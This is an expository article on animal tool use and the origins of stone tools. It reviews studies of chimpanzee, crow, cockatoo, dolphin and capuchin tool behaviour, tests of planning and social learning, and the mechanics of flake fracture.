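Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, need two tools to get termites from underground nests. The two make a tool set, because neither can do the other's job. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes how the chimpanzees use them. A chimpanzee arrives with a long plant stem in its mouth, but first pushes a stout stick almost straight down into the ground. It sniffs the stick to check whether it has broken into the nest. It then pulls the end of the stem through its teeth to fray it into a brush, which termites bite more readily, and feeds the stem down the tunnel.

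In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) found it revealing which tools the chimpanzees brought with them. They analysed about 25 hours of film from cameras at termite nests, including above-ground mounds where chimpanzees sometimes clear the exit holes with a twig.

| Tool | Chimpanzee arrived with it | Supply near the nest |
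|---|---|---|
| Fishing probe | 190 of 239 cases | Fragile, and made from only one or two preferred herbs |
| Puncturing stick | 8 of 42 | Lasts for weeks or months, and often left at the nest |
| Twig for clearing holes | 0 of 18 | Suitable twigs are common |

The chimpanzees mostly carried the tool they were least likely to find on arrival. On seven occasions they brought both a puncturing stick and a probe to an underground nest. They never brought a puncturing stick to an above-ground mound, where it would have been useless, and they never arrived at an underground nest with only a puncturing stick.

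This pattern suggests that the chimpanzees had a particular type of nest in mind, but the cameras covered only a small area around each nest. The footage usually could not show how far a chimpanzee had carried its tool or whether it had seen the nest before collecting the tool. A chimpanzee could also learn from experience to pick up a good stem whenever it is near a familiar nest.

Captive Goffin's cockatoos can also use a tool set. In experiments that Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues published in 2023, the birds pierced a membrane in a box with a short, pointed stick and then fished out a cashew with a longer, flexible tool. When the job needed both tools, some birds carried them to the box together. *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)* describes a different task, in which the birds had to use two objects at the same time, each with its own function.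 Five of 11 birds solved it, and the three that reached the researchers' standard then succeeded every time.

### Joining pieces into a longer tool

A compound tool consists of joined parts that do not work separately. For a long time, the best-known animal example was Sultan, one of Köhler's chimpanzees, who fitted one bamboo pole into another to reach bananas. He did this only after handling the poles for more than an hour, and after a person had given him a hint by putting a finger into the hollow end of one.

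Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, tested whether crows could do the same without help. Their eight wild-caught birds were familiar with simple tools but had never seen this task. Food lay on a track inside a transparent box, 15 cm behind a narrow slot. All eight crows quickly learned to slide it out with a 15 cm wooden rod. The researchers then replaced the rods with pieces only 8 cm long. Some were hollow syringe barrels, and others were thinner solid rods that would stick inside the barrels if a crow pushed hard enough. Two pieces joined with a 1 cm overlap make a tool about 15 cm long, just enough to reach the food.

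Each crow had up to six 12-minute trials. Four joined two pieces and got the food, while the other four kept poking at it with single pieces.

| Crow | Time handling pieces before first success | Failed attempts to join pieces | First successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumulte | 4 min 42 s | 0 | 2nd |
| Jungle | 5 min 33 s | 10 | 3rd |
| Mango | 3 min 55 s | 7 | 5th |
| Tabou | 5 min 8 s | 3 | 6th |

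All four also joined new materials, including drinking straws, and joined pieces scattered on the floor, although one of Tumulte's tools fell apart before she got the food.

The researchers next checked whether the crows joined pieces because they needed a longer tool or because they liked joining them. They put the food either at the original distance or only 6 cm away, where a single piece would reach it. When the food was far away, the crows used a joined tool first in 79% of trials, compared with 29% when it was near. All four birds showed this difference, but it was statistically significant for only two.

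In the last test, the pieces were about 5 cm long and the food was 12 cm away. With the same overlap, two pieces reach 9 cm and three reach 13 cm. Jungle and Tabou made two-piece tools, tried them and never added a third piece. Mango tried to add one in his first trial, but his tools were not firm enough until the fourth trial. He got the food with three-piece tools in five of the 12 trials and also made some four-piece tools. Von Bayern and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence of a non-human animal joining more than two pieces.

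The crows cannot have learned to make their first joined tools gradually through reward, because joining pieces had never earned them food before. An accident is harder to rule out. New Caledonian crows naturally push sticks into holes, so one might have been probing a barrel for food when the pieces stuck together, and then noticed that it was holding a longer tool. Von Bayern and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the crows were mainly interested in the visible food in the box and pushed the pieces together slowly and hard, not with the quick movements they use when searching for prey. They then took each joined tool straight to the box.

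The researchers suggest that the crows may have simulated the result mentally, but say that the process "remains opaque" and that calling it insight would explain nothing. Mango's longer tools are the best evidence that the pieces were not joined by accident, since he had to treat a finished tool as a part for another one. But by then he had already learned that joining pieces makes a tool longer, so the longer tools do not show how he came to join the first two pieces.

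### How a tool task divides into steps

Researchers can only compare long tool tasks if they divide them up in the same way. Wiltshire, Wessling and colleagues (2026), in *The Forms and Structures of Chimpanzee Algae Fishing*, did this for chimpanzees in Guinea that collect underwater algae with sticks up to 4 m long. They analysed film of 62 adults at 21 pools and divided the activity into three nested units:

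| Unit | What it covers | Number analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Session | From first touching the water to stopping or leaving | 181 |
| Sequence | From dipping the tool to eating the algae or giving up | 2,140 |
| Dip | From the tool entering the water to coming out | 2,431 |

They also described the actions at three levels of detail, the broadest of which had eight stages, such as acquiring a tool, fishing and eating. The stages contained 21 behaviours, which the chimpanzees carried out using 64 finer elements. For example, fishing includes gripping the tool, which a chimpanzee can do with its fist or between two fingers. The order of the main stages hardly varied, because a chimpanzee cannot eat algae before pulling it out. At the finest level, the film contained 1,468 different sequences.

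The chimpanzees moved the stick underwater in four main ways: circling it, swaying it from side to side, flicking it up and down, or dunking it with little other movement. Of the 46 adults with enough usable film, six used all four movements, 12 used three, 20 used two and eight used only one. Some of this variation arises because some chimpanzees were filmed less than others, since every chimpanzee with only one movement had fewer than 50 recorded dips. But individuals also varied their technique, changing their grip or movement between sequences in 65% of sessions, though hardly ever during a dip.

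Adult chimpanzees usually settle on one best movement for cracking nuts. Wiltshire and colleagues suggest that algae fishing has no single best method because the depth of the water, the current and the amount of algae all change. They also found that the chimpanzees brought a tool with them in 66% of the sessions where this could be seen. As at Goualougo, the cameras do not show how far they had carried the tool.

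### Choosing a tool for later

Keeping a tool for a short time may take little foresight. According to *New Caledonian crows keep 'valuable' hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools*, the crows take more care of their hooked tools between catches, but they may need the tool again almost immediately. The spoon test involves a longer wait. It is named after an Estonian story, retold in Science News' *Mental Leap*, about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed. In the animal version, the subject has to choose a tool before it can be used and have it ready when the opportunity comes.

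*Apes save tools for future use* (2006), by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, reports a test of whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool for later. The apes first learned to get grapes from a device with a plastic pipe. In the test, a transparent panel blocked the device, and each ape could take any of four objects, the pipe and three useless ones. It then had to leave the room, and the researchers removed whatever it left behind. To get the grapes later, the ape had to take the pipe with it and bring it back.

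In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) adapted the test for ravens. The ravens learned to use a stone to open a box and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Later, the birds had to choose the stone or cap from a tray while the box or person was absent.

| Animals | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three bonobos and three orangutans | 1 hour | Succeeded in 7 of 16 trials on average, with a range of 2 to 15 |
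| Kuno, a bonobo | 14 hours | Succeeded in 8 of 12 trials |
| Ravens choosing a stone | 15 minutes | Chose correctly in nearly 80% of trials |
| Ravens | 17 hours | Chose correctly in 89% of trials |

The ape results come from Science News and Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. The raven figure for the shorter delay comes from Scientific American, and the figure for the longer delay comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists say ravens display foresight, a trait thought unique to apes*. The researchers expected an animal choosing at random to be right about a quarter of the time.

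### The objection from past reward

An animal can pass these tests without thinking about the future. The pipe and the stone had led to food during training, while the other objects never had, so the animals may just have come to prefer the useful object. Daniel Povinelli told Science News that the other objects were effectively meaningless to the apes.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this explanation with a computer simulation. In his model, an object gains value from whatever usually follows it:

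*change in w* = *α*(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *w* is the learned value of the object, *u* is the inborn value of what comes next, *w*′ is the learned value of what comes next, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* to 0.2 and the value of the food to 6. The following example assumes that all learned values start at zero and leaves out the small costs he assigned to each action. The first time a raven uses the stone, the box gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 because food follows it. The second time, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 because the box follows it. After six rounds, the stone is worth about 2.1, more than the small treat, worth 2, that the ravens could take instead in some trials. After 35 rounds, it is worth almost 6.

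The simulated animals chose the right object at rates broadly similar to those of the real ones. As in the experiments, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. These learned values last a long time, so a delay of 17 hours matters little. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no special predisposition. Lind's model cannot imagine future events, but it meets this definition.

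Mulcahy and Call included a control for past reward. Four other apes got food if they brought back the right tool, without having to use it. If the tool had merely become attractive, these apes should have carried it as often as the others did. Two never brought it back, and the other two seldom did. This result fits Lind's simulation least well, but it is weak evidence for planning because the connection between the tool and the food was also less obvious to these apes.

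A better control gives the animal several tools that have all led to food, so it must choose the right one for the coming task. In a 2018 study by Kirsten Dickerson and colleagues, children under five chose at random between two valued objects, although they remembered which problem they had seen. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows a similar test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier evidence for planning in animals.

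The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised the timing of the test, using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute, waited five minutes in another compartment and chose one of five objects. Ten minutes later, it could return to the tube. In the test, the crow saw the platform or the dispenser instead. The choices were the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of apple that the crow could eat at once.

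Nine crows started training and four reached the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their ten trials, where chance would give two. A general preference for rewarded objects cannot explain the three high scores, because it should have led the crows to choose the stick, which had most recently earned them food. The correct choice also changed between the stone and the hook.

A more specific association could still explain these results. The crows had learned to use the stone with the platform, so seeing the platform might have made the stone more attractive for the next few minutes. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. They propose letting the crow see someone remove or destroy the platform before it chooses. If crows choose the stone because they expect to use it later, they should then take the apple instead.

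Researchers can also test planning by varying how many tools an animal will need. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Bräuer and Call gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans time to make tools before they had brief access to food. When the task required eight tools, the apes made fewer than two on average, according to Musgrave and colleagues. The apes may have expected to need a tool without working out how many. Wild chimpanzees at Goualougo sometimes carry spare fishing probes, but only 17 of the 190 probes they brought to termite nests were carried with other probes.

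## How tool skills arise in a species and in an individual

New Caledonian crows don't need to be taught to pick up a stick and poke it into a hole, but they have to learn what a food dispenser or a syringe barrel does. Young chimpanzees seem to depend much more on having skilled adults around. Most animals never use tools, although many could.

### Tool use without a teacher

To find out whether a species inherits its tool use, researchers raise young animals away from tool-using adults, give them suitable materials and see whether they use tools anyway. Colbourne and Auersperg list three bird species that develop basic stick use under these conditions: New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and woodpecker finches.

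Ben Kenward and his colleagues raised New Caledonian crows by hand. The chicks began to wander outside the nest at 25 or 26 days old. About a week later, they were handling objects in ways that resembled adult tool use, and they did this more every week. But Miller and colleagues note that young crows that had watched their human foster parents use tools spent more time handling tools, and that the demonstrations influenced which objects they chose.

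Hawaiian crows have survived only in captivity since the early 2000s, so researchers could test almost the whole species. Cosmos' *Hawaiian crows wield tools just like their New Caledonian cousins* reports that they tested 104 of the 109 surviving birds, and that 78% used tools spontaneously. The share was higher among adults. According to *Discovery of species-wide tool use in the Hawaiian crow*, juveniles became competent tool users without training or contact with adults that could have shown them how. The University of St Andrews' *Tropical crow species is highly skilled tool user* (2016) reports that Richard James of the University of Bath ran computer simulations and found it unlikely that one captive bird had started using tools and the others had copied it.

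In the experiment with woodpecker finches, every inexperienced juvenile learned to use twigs to get beetle larvae out of an artificial tree trunk. Some adults did not learn, even after watching skilled birds. *Naive, captive long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis fascicularis) fail to individually and socially learn pound-hammering* suggests that the finches may have to start using tools during a sensitive period early in life.

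A bird can inherit a skill and still vary it. Five young woodpecker finches worked out how to lever food upwards in an artificial horizontal trunk, a movement that would be no use in the wild. New Caledonian crows, however, may need to learn the design of pandanus tools rather than inherit it. Captive crows that were already good with sticks did not make these tools when researchers gave them the leaves.

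Biologists disagree about how inherited tool use begins. John Alcock suggested that a finch carrying a twig for its nest once poked its beak into a crevice, dislodged an insect by accident and repeated the action. Gavin Hunt, Russell Gray and Alex Taylor replied that nest building is too far removed from foraging. In their view, the older behaviour must closely resemble the new one and occur in the same context, as when a wasp that already places stones on its burrow begins to pound with one. For crows, a likely starting point is caching, pushing food into holes to hide it.

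Once tools bring in enough food, natural selection can also adapt the body to them. New Caledonian and Hawaiian crows have unusually straight bills and a wide field of binocular vision, which help them aim a stick. Human hands and wrists also seem to be adapted to tool use, and babies start to hammer with objects at about six months. Humans are also the most flexible tool users, so tool use with an inherited basis need not be rigid.

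### Why so few species use tools

All three of these birds come from remote islands. Milius argues in *Hawaiian crows ace tool-user test* that the ecology of these islands favors tool use, because there are no true woodpeckers to compete for insects in crevices and few predators to attack a bird with its head in a hole. Some monkeys that use stone tools also live on islands, including long-tailed macaques in Thailand and the only white-faced capuchins known to pound with stones, in Panama. But bearded capuchins and chimpanzees use tools on the mainland, so isolation can't be essential.

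Hidden food probably matters more. In the dry zone of Santa Cruz in the Galápagos, nearly all adult woodpecker finches use tools in the dry season, when they catch half their prey that way. Foraging with tools takes longer, but the prey is rich in protein and fat. In the island's wet cloud forest, where insects are plentiful on the surface, finches rarely use tools. Bearded capuchins that open palm nuts with stones gain 46% more calories.

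Dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, push marine sponges along the seabed with their snouts. Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, foraged this way themselves to see what it caught. The fish they found had no swim bladders and hid in sand littered with rubble. Echolocation works poorly on such prey, so a dolphin has to probe for it, and a sponge protects its snout. Wearing a sponge also has sensory drawbacks, which help explain why so few dolphins do it, according to a later study led by Ellen Jacobs and described in Georgetown University's *Some Dolphins Use Tools to Hunt, Revealing Insights Into Cultural Transmission*.

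Researchers still disagree about whether useful opportunities are rare. Michael Hansell and Graeme Ruxton argue that a tool is seldom better than a suitable beak or claw. Hunt and his colleagues think animals could reach plenty of food with tools but don't. These views are hard to decide between because few measurements exist of what tool use adds to an animal's diet, as *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* points out. Opportunity alone is clearly not enough, though, since chimpanzees crack nuts in some places west of the Sassandra River in Côte d'Ivoire but not east of it, where similar forest has both nuts and stones.

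Larger brains are another possible explanation. Tool-using birds have a relatively large nidopallium, a forebrain region that biologists compare to the mammalian neocortex, and a more folded cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Among primates, tool use, innovation and social learning are also linked to tactical deception and extracting hidden food. Simon Reader and colleagues combined measures of all five into a single factor, which correlated with neocortex size.

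These correlations don't explain why tool use begins. Many large-brained species never use tools, and in bony fish brain size isn't directly associated with tool use. The need to reach hidden food might favour both larger brains and tool use, without either causing the other. Researchers have trained Japanese macaques, marmosets, large-billed crows and degus (small South American rodents) to use tools, in some cases over thousands of trials. These species evidently have enough brain and dexterity to learn, but none is known to use tools regularly in the wild.

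### A drive to combine objects

Colbourne and Auersperg propose that these animals lack the motivation to combine objects. Some animals push sticks into holes, bang stones on the ground or put one object on top of another, even when no food is available. An animal that does this often will occasionally produce a useful effect, and will get better at handling objects. They hypothesize that this drive to combine objects underlies all tool use directed at external targets, from the wasp's pebble to the chimpanzee's termite probe.

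They leave out tool use directed at the animal's own body, such as Veronika's scratching, because it seems to arise more easily. Owners have reported it in 28 species of pet parrot.

The hypothesis replaces two older divisions, one between instinctive and intelligent tool users and another, which Hunt and his colleagues defended, between birds and primates. They argued that birds inherit a disposition to use one kind of tool and learn a little more within their family, while primates rely on a concept of what tools do and learn from a wider social circle. Goffin's cockatoos don't fit this account of birds well. Only some of them use tools, each grips them in its own way, and the species neither hides food nor weaves nests. Capuchins are primates, but they inherit a tendency to bang food on hard surfaces, and pounding is their main form of tool use. Colbourne and Auersperg therefore place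 species along a range, from specialists that combine objects in one or two ways to opportunists that try many combinations.

They make five predictions:

1. Species with a stronger drive to combine objects will invent tool use more often.
2. Tool users will make more complex combinations than closely related species that don't use tools.
3. Captivity, easy food and safety from predators will increase play with objects, and with it tool use.
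4. Young animals will combine objects before they use tools, and tool use will most likely start at the age when they combine objects most.
5. The form of the tool use will match the form of the combinations, so animals that insert things will become probers.

Earlier experiments by Auersperg and several colleagues bear on these predictions. They gave nine parrot species and three crow species boards with tubes, holes and poles, along with loose sticks, rings, balls and cubes, but no food reward. The known tool users combined loose objects at high rates. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows combined three loose objects at once. The crows mostly inserted objects and never stacked rings on poles, while the cockatoos did both, which fits their more varied tool use. The cockatoos combined objects in these tests before any bird in their group had used a tool.

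Kenward's team found that young ravens and New Caledonian crows spent similar amounts of time handling objects, but the New Caledonian crows combined them more. As the ravens grew up, food caching replaced most of their combining, but the New Caledonian crows kept combining objects even after they could use tools.

A study of macaques in Bali comes closest to a direct test of the fifth prediction. Camilla Cenni and colleagues recorded how individual monkeys played with stones, then gave them puzzle boxes. Monkeys that often pounded with stones in play were more likely to solve a box that required pounding. But monkeys that often dropped stones in play were no more likely to solve a box that required dropping one.

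Most of this evidence is correlational, and the first prediction is partly true by definition, since cracking a nut with a stone is itself a way of combining objects. The predictions about timing and form are more informative. Causation could also run the other way, with New Caledonian crows combining objects so much because natural selection has already adapted them to tool use. Colbourne and Auersperg reply that great apes have no such specialisation, so in apes the drive to combine objects probably came before tool use.

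### Captive and opportunistic users

Zoo animals have time to play and little need to search for food, so they offer a rough test of the third prediction. In captivity, bonobos use about as wide a range of tools as chimpanzees, but wild bonobos rarely use tools to get food. Researchers have seen only a few wild gorillas use tools, yet in a survey of a dozen zoos nearly all the gorillas did. Captive blue jays, which are not known to use tools in the wild, have torn strips from newspaper and used them to rake in food pellets.

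Two species of crow joined this list at Singapore Zoo in December 2023, as *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin, 2025) describes. Researchers had left out a task for hornbills, with cups of food pellets at the bottom of two tubes made from plastic bottles. The tool was a chopstick with a hook at each end. Three house crows and two Sunda crows, rescued about a year earlier, could fly in and out of the enclosure.

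A Sunda crow took the chopstick to a perch and tried to hide it in a crevice while the other crows pecked at the bottles. It then came back and lifted out a cup after several attempts. The researchers baited the apparatus again and started filming. A house crow that had seen the task solved only once then examined the bottle, inserted the hook and got the food. This was the first report of tool use in Sunda crows. An earlier report had described tool use in house crows, which used a leaf to get ants out of a hole.

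Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin think the crow family inherited a general ability to solve physical problems from its common ancestor, and that each species applies this ability to tool use when it needs to. The Sunda crow's behaviour fits the object-combination hypothesis at least as well, because the bird tried pushing the stick into a crevice before using it on the bottle. Both explanations have to take into account that the task was easy, since the crows were given the tool and the hook at each end meant they could not pick it up the wrong way round. Nobody had measured how often these birds combined objects beforehand, and the house crow may have learned from the Sunda crow.

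### Reinvention or copying

Researchers have long disagreed about that last possibility. Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, argue that most animals work out the form of their tool use for themselves, and that being around others mainly changes how often the behaviour appears. They distinguish copying, in which a learner reproduces another animal's movements or finished product, from non-copying social learning, in which other animals only draw the learner's attention to a place or an object. In the second case, a young capuchin might go to an anvil because others gather there, play with the stones and discover pounding by itself.

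*The fourth dimension of tool use* argues that a skilled animal can help young ones learn even after it has left. Stones and broken shells stay beside an anvil, where young monkeys can practise with them, while a stick used to probe a nest in a tree usually falls to the ground. This difference may help explain why more groups of capuchins crack nuts than probe nests in trees.

Bandini and Tennie favour the hypothesis that each species has a "zone of latent solutions", which contains every behaviour that its members could invent without copying. Local traditions of these behaviours can arise because each animal that uses a tool prompts its neighbours to reinvent the same behaviour. Two chimpanzee groups could therefore differ for generations even if no chimpanzee ever copied another's movements.

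To support this view, they read more than 200 papers and collected cases in which animals produced a behaviour they had no known experience of. They left out animals that people had raised or trained intensively. In their own experiments, two captive chimpanzees in separate groups scooped with sticks the way wild chimpanzees do to gather algae, and three in separate groups pounded with sticks. In another study, six chimpanzees used a rigid tool and then a flexible one on an artificial termite mound, but most attempts did not involve both tools, and few succeeded.

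These cases show that reinvention is possible, but not how common it is, because the collection would exclude any study in which inexperienced animals failed.

Nut cracking is the main example of a tool skill that chimpanzees seem to need to learn from others. Some wild chimpanzees never learn it even in groups where others do, and at Bossou in Guinea young chimpanzees begin between three and a half and six years old, according to *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*. Koops, Soumah and colleagues (2022) tested whether the chimpanzees of Seringbara, only 6 km from Bossou, would invent nut cracking (*Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*). In four experiments, they provided materials that included palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit and nuts that were already cracked. The Independent reported that the chimpanzees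 were curious at first but lost interest over several months without cracking a nut. Koops concluded that chimpanzees need a model to learn from, and that their culture is more like human culture than researchers usually assume.

An animal's failure to invent something in a few months is weak evidence that no individual could invent it. Some chimpanzee must have been the first to crack a nut, so the dispute is about whether ordinary chimpanzees could do it without help. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, another study in which no chimpanzee cracked a nut, acknowledges that the evidence does not settle this. Chimpanzees in Cameroon may have invented nut cracking separately from those in West Africa, but researchers inferred this from sounds and from stones that people might have used. A captive chimpanzee called Mawa cracked nuts without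 a demonstration, but so quickly that the researchers assumed she had done it before.

Failures in captivity are also hard to interpret. Wild long-tailed macaques pound shellfish with stones, but the inexperienced captive macaques mentioned earlier did not learn to do so, either on their own or from demonstrations. They may have been too old to learn, or uninterested.

A stronger experiment first establishes that animals fail at a task on their own and then gives them a demonstrator to watch. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports such an experiment with two groups of chimpanzees in large woodland enclosures. None of them solved a multi-step task during three months of access to it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee from each group to demonstrate the solution. Within two months, 14 of the other 66 chimpanzees had learned it, each after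 seeing it work at least nine times.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they do not work out alone. It weakens the claim that an individual chimpanzee could invent everything that chimpanzees do. But the task was artificial, and most of the chimpanzees did not learn it even with a demonstrator. The evidence also doesn't show how much of their tool use in the wild depends on such learning.

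Animals can also learn what a tool achieves without imitating how another animal uses it. Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2014), in *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, let six cockatoos watch Figaro, a male who had invented stick use. Another six saw hidden magnets move the tools or the food. All three males that had watched Figaro learned to use a tool, and two later made their own, but none of the three females learned to use one. The successful males used different movements from Figaro's, so they seem to have learned from him that a stick could bring in the food and then found their own technique.

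### Chimpanzees that give up their tools

A mother can also help by giving her young a working tool. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees at Goualougo do this with termite probes. Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, looked for the same thing at Dindefelo in Senegal. They had 14 hours and 58 minutes of film from 2017 to 2025, showing chimpanzees fishing for algae and termites and dipping sticks into nests of army ants. In that time, 33 tools changed hands:

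| How the tool changed hands | Number |
|---|---|
| The recipient picked up a tool that the user had just abandoned | 14 |
| The user let the recipient take the tool | 13 |
| An adult female picked up a piece that had fallen off a tool in use | 3 |
| The recipient took the tool while the user protested | 2 |
| The user offered the tool | 1 |

The researchers compared up to 30 seconds before and after each transfer, leaving out the abandoned tools. Both chimpanzees had to be visible long enough, so the comparison covered at most 10 users and 11 recipients.

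| Measure | Original user, after the transfer | Recipient, after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time using tools | Down by at least 32 percentage points on average | Up by at least 56 percentage points |
| Tool insertions per second | Down by at least 0.18 | Up by at least 0.24 |
| Mouthfuls per second | No significant change | Up by at least 0.02 |

Sánchez-Megías and colleagues call these transfers teaching because they meet a widely used functional definition, which doesn't require the teacher to intend to teach. The teacher must act in the learner's presence, gain nothing immediately or lose something by acting, and help the learner acquire a skill. In the researchers' view, the tool user loses time with the tool, and the transfer helps the recipient by giving it extra practice and food.

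The first two conditions are easier to accept than the third. Much of the before-and-after difference is automatic, because a chimpanzee that gives up its only tool has to stop or find another, and one that receives a tool can start using it. The increase in the recipients' eating was statistically significant only in comparisons of four or five transfers. More importantly, 30 seconds of film can show that a young chimpanzee had a chance to practise, but not that it became more skilful. Some recipients were not learners, since in at least 13 of the 33 cases the tool went to an adult or from an infant to an older juvenile.

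One recording looks much more like teaching. In February 2018 a mother called Soukki was dipping for ants near her daughter Saïsaï, aged between three and a half and four. When Saïsaï began to walk away, Soukki left her stick in the nest, went after her, took her by the arms and brought her back. Saïsaï then pulled out the stick and ate the ants on it. She had already dipped with her own stick a few minutes earlier, so this was extra practice.

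The researchers also filmed a juvenile male slapping a rock while an infant tried to break a baobab fruit on it. He later cracked a fruit open in front of the infant, who ate a piece. They suggest he may have been encouraging the infant, but accept that he may have been trying to steal the fruit.

Chimpanzee mothers give more help at some sites than at others. At Goualougo, where termite fishing requires two tools and a frayed probe, mothers often divide a tool or move to make the transfer easier. At Gombe, where the technique is simpler, they more often just let go of a tool, as the Dindefelo chimpanzees did. This supports the idea that harder skills call for more active teaching, although the evidence comes from only three sites.

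Tool transfers do not rule out individual learning. A young chimpanzee that receives a good stick at the right place still has to learn how to use it, perhaps by trial and error. Bandini and Tennie could accept the Dindefelo transfers as teaching and still deny that the young chimpanzees copied a technique.

### Dolphins that trap fish in shells

Besides sponges, some dolphins in Shark Bay use the large, empty shells of sea snails. A dolphin chases a fish into a shell, pushes its snout into the opening, carries the shell to the surface and shakes the water and the fish into its mouth. This behaviour, called shelling, is rare. According to the University of Western Australia's *Shelling out for dinner*, researchers identified 1,035 dolphins in 5,278 encounters with groups and saw only 19 individuals shelling, 42 times in all.

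A team led by Sonja Wild combined data on dolphins' genes and habitat with 12 years of records of which dolphins spent time together, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Shelling out for dinner*. Shelling seemed to spread among dolphins that associated with each other, not from mother to calf. In the University of Konstanz's *Shelling out for dinner*, Wild said this surprised her because calves usually learn their mothers' foraging methods.

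Levengood, Hume and colleagues (2026) reported shelling in Hervey Bay, on the opposite side of Australia, in *Observations of Shelling Behavior and Potential Evidence of Vertical Social Learning*. Their conference abstract, *Shell Yeah!*, describes four observations between 2013 and 2025, involving four adults and a calf. In one, a drone filmed a mother dropping her shell to chase an escaping fish. Three minutes later, her calf surfaced in the same place with its snout in the shell's opening, as hers had been, and slapped the shell on the water.

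The abstract describes this as the first evidence of "direct maternal social transmission (or teaching)" of shelling, but the title of the published paper refers only to "potential evidence", which is more accurate. The mother may have left the shell behind only because she was chasing a fish. The calf could have copied her, or her use of the shell could have drawn its interest, after which it put its snout in the obvious place. None of the observations confirmed a catch, and one calf does not overturn the evidence from Shark Bay that dolphins learn shelling from their companions.

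Levengood and colleagues also conclude that dolphins on the two coasts invented shelling independently. If so, a dolphin can develop the behaviour without ever having seen it, as Bandini and Tennie would expect, even if most dolphins that use shells first become interested in them through their mothers or companions.

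## Stone tools and the build-up of human designs

Sticks, leaves and sponges rot, so researchers know very little about the history of most animal tool use. Stone lasts much longer. The stone tools of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) go back at least 2.6 million years, perhaps 3.3 million. Over that time, hominins went from knocking sharp flakes off cobbles to gluing stone points onto wooden shafts. To interpret this record, archaeologists first have to distinguish stones that somebody flaked on purpose from stones that broke by accident.

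### How a blow detaches a flake

A knapper makes stone tools by striking flakes off a core with a hammerstone. The surface of the core that the hammerstone hits is called the platform. Flint, obsidian and fine-grained quartzite suit this work because they have no layers to divert a crack, so a skilled knapper can predict where it will go.

A hard blow opens a ring-shaped crack around the point of contact. The crack spreads downwards and outwards in a Hertzian cone, the same shape that an airgun pellet punches out of a window. If the blow lands far from any edge, the cone stays inside the stone and nothing comes off. Near an edge, the crack can turn and run roughly parallel to the core's outer face until it reaches the surface and frees a flake. Part of the cone remains on the flake as a swelling called the bulb of percussion, just below the platform. This smooth, curved break is called conchoidal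 fracture because it looks like a shell.

The edge of the core has to be fairly sharp for this to work. Archaeologists measure its sharpness by the exterior platform angle, which is the angle between the platform and the core's outer face. The crack can follow the outer face when this angle is well under 90 degrees, but flakes become much harder to remove as it approaches 90.

The knapper must also choose how far from the edge to strike, a distance called the platform depth. A deeper platform gives a bigger flake but needs a harder or better-angled blow. In a laboratory experiment in *Reconstructing hammerstone size flake by flake*, a hammer falling 1.18 m and striking square to the platform removed no flakes at depths beyond 8 mm and left only a cone. When it struck at a slant of 20 or 40 degrees, the same hammer at the same speed removed flakes at depths of 16 mm and more.

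*Introducing platform surface interior angle (PSIA) and its role in flake formation* found that the platform's width follows from the angle of the Hertzian cone, which is constant, and the shape of the platform's edge. According to *The mediating effect of platform width on the size and shape*, archaeologists still have only an elementary understanding of how a knapper's choices affect a flake's shape, partly because they cannot easily infer the hammer's size and speed from an ancient flake.

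Each flake leaves a scar that changes the core. A skilled knapper can turn the core over and use the scar as the next platform, or remove a flake just to restore a good angle. Careless blows tend to leave small steps in the surface that stop later cracks short. A long series of flakes from a core that stays workable is much better evidence of design than one good flake, which is weak evidence because a stone breaks the same way whatever the person or animal striking it intends.

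### Monkeys that make flakes by accident

Bearded capuchins in Serra da Capivara National Park, Brazil, sometimes pound one stone on another. *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues, 2016) reported that the monkeys break the stones deliberately but produce sharp-edged flakes unintentionally. About half the flakes had conchoidal fractures (Morton, 2017, *Monkeys smash stone tool theories*). The monkeys never tried to cut or scrape with the flakes. The researchers suggest that the capuchins may pound the stones to get powdered silicon, a nutrient, or to remove lichen (University of Oxford, *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’*).

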